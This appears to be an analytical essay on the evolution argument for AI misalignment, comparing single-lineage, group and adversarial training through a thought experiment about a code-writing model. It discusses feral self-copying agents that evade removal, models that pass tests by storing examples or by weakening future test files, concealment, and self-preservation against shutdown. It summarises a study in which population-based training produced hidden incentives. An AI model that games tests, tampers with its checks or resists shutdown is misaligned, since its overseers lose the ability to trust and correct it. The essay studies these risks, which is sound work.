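| 0 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 100 | 250 | 71% |
| 3 | 1 | 125 | 99% |

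The sweeps remove nearly all the copies, but if the remaining ones multiply again, almost all of their descendants will be good at hiding, even though nobody deliberately bred them for this trait or rewarded it in training.

Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help with the defence. The comparison is reasonable for simple self-copying programs but weaker for systems that can plan, because defenders have not yet faced a computer virus that can do so.

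The two sides disagree less about policy than about theory. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation, arguing that uncertainty is no reason to wait when the damage could be irreversible. Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close the danger is, but he supports their proposed safety measures and says self-replicating agents should probably be banned.

Rana and Singh, who joined the exchange a week after the reply, say that regulators need a way to tell when a system has crossed from one scenario to the other. They would check five things:

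- whether the system can start new copies of itself
- whether prompts, memories, code or other changes persist in later versions
- whether something produces new variants, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification
- whether rewards, popularity, sales or the ability to evade removal affect which variants continue
- whether the system has access to tools such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

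An ordinary chatbot may meet several of these conditions, but it can't start new copies of itself. An agent that could rent its own computers and pass its memories to new copies might meet all five, even if its underlying model was trained as a single lineage and hasn't changed since. Rana and Singh propose forbidding agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own and requiring developers of high-impact agents to record each version's ancestry.

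## What follows for the evolution argument

An agent that can copy itself belongs to a population however its developers trained it. Most of the debate about the evolution argument concerns ordinary training, though, and a thought experiment helps to show which premises need a population there. A developer has a language model that writes short programs from written descriptions. Starting from the same weights each time, the developer fine-tunes the model in three ways:

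| Set-up | What decides the reward | What can replace the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | A fixed set of tests, which each program passes or fails | Nothing |
| In a group of eight | The same fixed tests | Copies of the two best members, which regularly overwrite the two worst |
| Against opponents | Tests from other models, which replace one another according to how many mistakes they catch | Nothing |

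The fixed tests reuse the examples in the descriptions, so a program that stores those examples and their answers can pass without calculating anything.

### Whether evolution had one criterion

Premise 1 is that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes. Critics object that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself what selection favours. Selection favoured dark moths when soot blackened English woods, and light ones again when the air cleared. In both periods the favoured moths had the higher fitness, but only because biologists define fitness that way.

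The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives the example of a farmer who breeds from his best milkers. He is breeding cows for milk, though one could also say he is "really" breeding them for fitness. If milk is the better description, then by the same reasoning evolution selected humans for mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding disease. People still do most of these things, so the critics find human history fairly reassuring. They add that developers can reward one thing consistently, which evolution never did.

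Some changes in evolution's direction come from outside, like the soot, but others come from rivals. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote can displace bacteria that make neither. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With the poison gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither replace them. The poison then becomes useful again. This cycle needs a population but no change in the surroundings.

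A reader's comment on Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) describes a gene that helps its carriers slightly while making everyone in the species reproduce less. Suppose that, when a fraction p of the population carries the gene, the average numbers of surviving offspring are

carriers: 1.1 − 0.3p
others: 1 − 0.3p

Carriers always do better by 0.1, so the gene spreads to everyone. Each individual then leaves only 0.8 offspring, so the population shrinks by a fifth every generation. The commenter concludes that evolution promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals. This is a single criterion, but it is meaningless for a lineage without rivals.

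The programming model has no equivalent of this gene when it trains alone. If a change to the weights makes all its programs fail more often, training tends to reverse it. The same is true in the group as long as each model's programs run separately. But if the eight models shared a computer, one might start writing programs that use more than their share of processor time. All eight models' programs would run more slowly, but the other seven models' programs would slow down the most and miss the time limit. Copying could then spread the behavior even as the group's average score fell.

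Defenders of the evolution argument reply that the target in reinforcement learning also changes, especially when several models learn together. In self-play, a trick stops earning rewards once opponents can defend against it. Against opponents, the programming model might first gain by handling empty inputs correctly, then by handling very large numbers. The critics answer that a game-playing program is always rewarded for winning, while selection first favours bacteria that make a poison and later favours those that don't. This difference is less clear in games with a rock-paper-scissors pattern, where training can also favour a strategy, then discourage it, then favour it again.

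The defenders also point out that nature's changes of direction aren't arbitrary. A breeder could choose moth colours at random, but selection through birds and soot favours whichever colour helps moths survive. So "survival and reproduction" reasonably describes what selection favours across all these changes, even if only as shorthand.

A steady target doesn't solve the problem that the evolution argument raises. The model that trains alone has a perfectly steady target and can still learn to write programs that store the examples. For the argument to work, premise 1 only has to establish that selection favoured certain drives because of an effect they had. This is true of the taste for sugar, whether one calls the effect fitness or nutrition, and it doesn't depend on rivals.

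### Whether humans abandoned it

Premise 2, that humans do not pursue fitness, is about human behaviour, so the choice of training set-up can't make it true or false. Critics say the premise exaggerates how much has changed. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, and most people still have children or want them. On this view, evolution gave humans many desires and a way of weighing them against one another, and modern people still weigh them that way.

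Soares grants that people love their children, but argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that this love is separate from genetic fitness, because parents would probably go on loving children who gave up their genomes. Love and fitness mostly go together in ordinary life. He expects a similar mismatch in an AI to grow once the AI leaves its training environment and has more options.

Cannell argues that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by something like the number of copies of their genes. If intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, he says, we should expect to find the ruins of extinct civilizations. Their absence is weak evidence, since we would also find no ruins if such intelligence had evolved only once. His critics add that people could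 have far more children than they do, so humans fall well short of what evolution favours despite numbering in the billions.

Cannell's argument, unlike premise 2, relies on a population. He accepts that the drives that lead people to reproduce fail in many individuals, perhaps most, but says this is irrelevant to the species. If too many people lost interest in having children, the genes of those who still wanted them would become more common.

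In single-lineage training, no other model can replace the programming model if it starts storing examples. In the group, another model might still be writing proper programs, but it will replace the faulty one only if it scores higher. The fixed tests give both full marks, so the faulty model isn't replaced there either.

### Whether training resembles evolution

Quintin Pope made the most detailed attack on premise 3 in an essay that won first prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Pope was mainly responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that breaks the methods that had kept it aligned. Soares had pointed to humans as a precedent, because their abilities grew enormously in a short evolutionary time.

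Pope explains the human case by how evolution and learning interact. Genes build a brain, which then learns nearly everything it knows during one lifetime. At two updates a second for 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion learning steps per generation, followed by one small change in the genes. For most animals, what an individual learned is lost when it dies. Human culture let some of it survive. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

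AI training doesn't have this bottleneck, as a comparison with the thought experiment shows:

| | Human evolution | Model alone | Model in a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the process changes directly | Genes that build a learning brain | Weights that produce behaviour | Weights, and the settings for training them |
| What passes on | Genes and, through culture, some learning | All of the weights | All of the winner's weights |

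Copying and culling brings back selection between learners without the waste Pope describes, because a copy keeps everything the winner has learned.

Pope also applies his argument to motives. People often describe humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and released into another, where its behaviour changed. He replies that a prehistoric forager and a modern city-dweller are two different brains that learned from different experiences. Differences between them therefore aren't evidence that a single trained system will behave differently when its surroundings change.

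Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, accepts some of these distinctions but not the conclusion. He argues that people would surely have been less worried about AI if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and if humans had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, so what actually happened must count as some evidence for worry.

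Their disagreement is partly about probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful learning systems tend to make sudden jumps. If the human jump was certain with that tendency but only 20% likely without it, learning of the jump should raise the 50% to 83%. If the jump was almost certain either way, the estimate should stay near 50%. Replying under Mowshowitz's post, Pope says the second case applies, because the way evolution works made a jump nearly inevitable once culture appeared.

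Mowshowitz also doubts that Pope's reading of human motives is reassuring. If each brain's aims depend on the details of its experience, an AI's aims may depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing. He also sees a close parallel to culture in AI systems that do AI research or produce training data for other AI systems.

Pope seems right that the human jump had a specific cause that single-lineage training lacks. His argument is less decisive about motives. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, but it bases those changes on outputs. A program that stores the examples produces the same test results as one that calculates the answers, so direct access to the weights doesn't let the training process distinguish between them.

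#### Selective breeding as a comparison

Several writers think selective breeding resembles training more closely than natural selection does. Breeders, like developers, control the environment and choose what to reward. This comparison also changes the standard for success. Sheepdog breeding succeeds if the dogs behave as the breeders wanted, even though the dogs don't try to maximize their number of descendants.

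By that standard, dogs have turned out fairly well, but even supporters of the comparison see limits to it. One of them imagines a scenario in which dogs bred to superhuman intelligence replace humanity with more devoted owners.

Training also gives developers some advantages over breeders. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, and they can't write an idea such as "what people want from a companion" into a dog's genes. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English. A language model can learn English and can also learn what people want from a companion, though learning what people want doesn't give it the same goals.

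The pessimist answers with cases in which breeding went wrong. Besides the bullying hens, he mentions insects that researchers selected for living in small groups. The researchers might have expected the insects to have fewer young, but the insects ate larvae instead.

Only one of these two failures needs a population, so the other can also occur in single-lineage training. Bullying benefited a hen only because she had neighbours, and the programming model has none when it trains alone. The insects met the researchers' criterion in an unwelcome way, and the programming model can do the same by storing the examples, with no other model involved.

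The optimist proposes closer supervision. Evolution gave very little feedback about how an animal should succeed, while developers can specify the right output for billions of inputs. In the thought experiment, testing each program on 10,000 random inputs would make stored examples useless. This works where developers can easily check the result. It describes learning to predict text, where every word provides feedback, better than it describes reinforcement fine-tuning, where a long answer may receive a single score.

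#### The defenders' answer

The pessimist concedes that gradient descent and natural selection differ but says the differences aren't "relevant to the morals I draw". A contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023) states one such moral without mentioning evolution: a model trained with some reward won't necessarily aim to maximize that reward, or even know what the reward is. The contributor considers evolution a perfectly good example but says other examples would also work.

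This answer protects the cautious conclusion that a trained AI might not pursue what its developers trained it for, which the programming model can illustrate in all three set-ups. But if defenders fall back on a conclusion that depends so little on evolution, they can't use human history to estimate how often training goes wrong, or how badly. Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim, that an AI's preferences are almost certain to differ from ours, needs other evidence about AI training.

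The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the differences between AI training and natural selection make matters worse. It says that even training AI systems in an imitation of prehistoric tribal life wouldn't produce human kindness, because gradient descent could find other ways to do well there, and most evolved animals didn't become like humans either. This is a good reason not to expect human values to appear automatically, but it is weaker evidence about models that developers train on human writing and then reward for particular kinds of behaviour.

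### Whether selfish drives need rivals

The rivalry argument depends much more on the set-up. Its first step is that competition favours selfish drives. This is plausible as a general tendency, and *The Selfish Machine* likewise treats ruthless competition as natural selection's default. The second step is that this kind of competition produces AI systems. That is false of the model that trains alone, at least for its fine-tuning, and only partly true of the group, where models can replace one another but normally can't affect one another's scores.

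A model trained against opponents can gain from another model's failure, although no rival can take its place. If the test-writers read each program to look for mistakes, the model could get more reward by writing correct programs, but also by writing convoluted ones whose mistakes are hard to find. Writing convoluted programs for this reason would be a mild form of the concealment that people worry about. It would come from a reward that depends on an opponent, just as the losses in the hawk-dove game come from how the animals treat one another.

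Removing rivals also removes a source of good drives. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace empathy to the need to tell friends from enemies. They suggest that early humans did this by using their own brains to model other people's, so seeing someone drop a rock on their toe made the observer wince too. They point out that an AI has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about humans in some other way. A model without a competitive past may therefore lack both the urge to dominate and the sympathy that developed alongside it.

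#### Self-preservation as a means

An AI might protect itself without ever having had a rival, as the coffee-fetching robot does when it avoids trucks. The same reasoning applies to all three versions of the programming model, but it matters more for long tasks. A model that spends a month on a large project can't finish if someone switches it off halfway, whereas a model that writes one short program and receives its reward immediately gains nothing by staying on afterwards.

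So it matters whether training rewards a model for the later effects of its actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that copying and culling can introduce such rewards by accident. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. A system trained only for its current accuracy has no incentive to change its users.

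They built a very small test of this. At each step, a learner either "cooperates" with its future self or "defects":

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the learners' objective was to maximize only the current reward, and defecting always makes that reward higher. Cooperation therefore counted as a failure, because it showed that a learner was responding to an incentive it should have ignored.

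Learners that trained alone by ordinary gradient steps almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which regularly copies some learners and removes others. The rewards stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often cooperated.

This happens because the copying step compares learners after their earlier choices have taken effect. At that point, a habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −0.5, so the program copies the cooperator. Cooperation was more common when copying happened more often and in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy.

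A population wasn't essential, however. Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with another outer layer of training that maximized total reward over several steps, and the learners cooperated again. Even without an outer layer, Q-learning, a different method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs, with learners cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because cooperation usually followed earlier cooperation, cooperating looked more valuable than it was.

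As one remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. Cooperating now helped a learner's rivals, so a cooperator fell behind them in the ranking. In most cases, cooperation dropped almost to the level of learners that trained alone, though it still reached 20% in one setting with a small population and very frequent copying.

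In a simulated news service with 20 learners, population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Only learners with an accuracy above about 60% showed the extra effect, which suggests that the problem may not appear in weak systems. Moving learners between environments didn't work well here. These toy experiments used tiny models, but they show that the same reward can produce different behaviour when developers add copying.

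*AI mistake seeding* describes how something similar might happen to language models. Suppose a judge gives a higher score to a model that corrects a mistake than to one that was right all along. If training rewards only the final response, it gives the model no reason to make the earlier mistake. But an outer layer that compares whole models might favour those that make mistakes so they can correct them. This is a hypothesis, and Krueger and colleagues' results make it worth testing in any group of models that developers copy and cull.

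For the programming model, the equivalent would be an action that pays off in later tasks, such as editing the test file when changes take effect only from the next task. If the model trains alone with a separate reward for each program, it gets no credit for weakening future tests. In the group, a model that happened to weaken its own tests would score better at the next comparison and would be copied. Copying can therefore favour tampering even when no model gains by harming another.

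#### What models learn from human writing

Language models could also acquire competitive traits from human text, because they learn to predict the writing of people whose ancestors competed for food, mates and status. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* considers a model that makes predictions without regard to their consequences but has to predict power-seeking agents such as humans. To predict them well, the model must be able to produce power-seeking words and plans.

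A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that copying human values into an AI wouldn't necessarily make it safe, because those values include self-preservation, ambition and a desire for dominance. A model that acquired these would have traits that evolved in a competitive population, even though it had never competed with anything itself.

But a model can predict a drive without having it. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say. They use this to argue that a model can imitate kindness without being kind, and the same reasoning applies equally to ambition. Human writing also contains a great deal of generosity and restraint, not just selfishness.

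All three versions of the programming model have learned the same things about human behaviour before fine-tuning, so any differences between them must come from fine-tuning. When a model trains alone, passing fixed tests does little to reward using what it has learned about deceiving people, but training against opponents might reward using some of it.

This makes the rivalry argument more plausible for language models than for systems that start from nothing. Selection among a few models provides too little information to create a survival instinct, but strengthening a habit that a model has already learned from text requires much less information. Competition could therefore matter even if it is brief and weak by evolutionary standards.

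### The costs of training alone

Training without rivals prevents some failures but hides others. The programming model that stores examples will keep getting full marks on the fixed tests, and comparing the eight models in the group won't reveal the problem, because they all face the same tests. An opponent that tries a new input exposes it immediately. The opponent doesn't need any prior information about the shortcut, since it earns a reward for any mistake it finds.

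Real programs have shown the same weakness. Self-play left KataGo with a blind spot that an adversary later found, and in PopuLoRA, one separate problem-setter was enough to prevent the collapse into trivial problems. An opponent can therefore be useful even if it never replaces the model it tests.

A single lineage also gives every deployed copy the same faults. Suppose any newly trained model has a 10% chance of a particular serious flaw, and a company needs 1,000 copies. It could use a single model or 100 copies each of ten unrelated models:

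| | One model | Ten unrelated models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of copies with the flaw | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that every copy has it | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chance that at least one copy has it | 10% | 65% |

Using several models makes it far less likely that everything will fail at once. Cannell sees the same protection in a species, which can survive the failure of many individuals. But if one flawed model could do irreversible damage, ten models are worse than one, because there is a greater chance that at least one is flawed.

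The figures for ten models are based on the optimistic assumption that the models' flaws are unrelated. Even Hedayatian and colleagues' separately trained adapters ended up with nearly the same style, and copying and culling make models still more alike. A group can therefore end up sharing the same flaw that a lone model would have.

One practical advantage of sharing weights is that developers who find and correct a flaw can replace all 1,000 copies with the repaired weights. With ten unrelated models, they would have to check each one separately, and a repair that worked on one might not work on the others.
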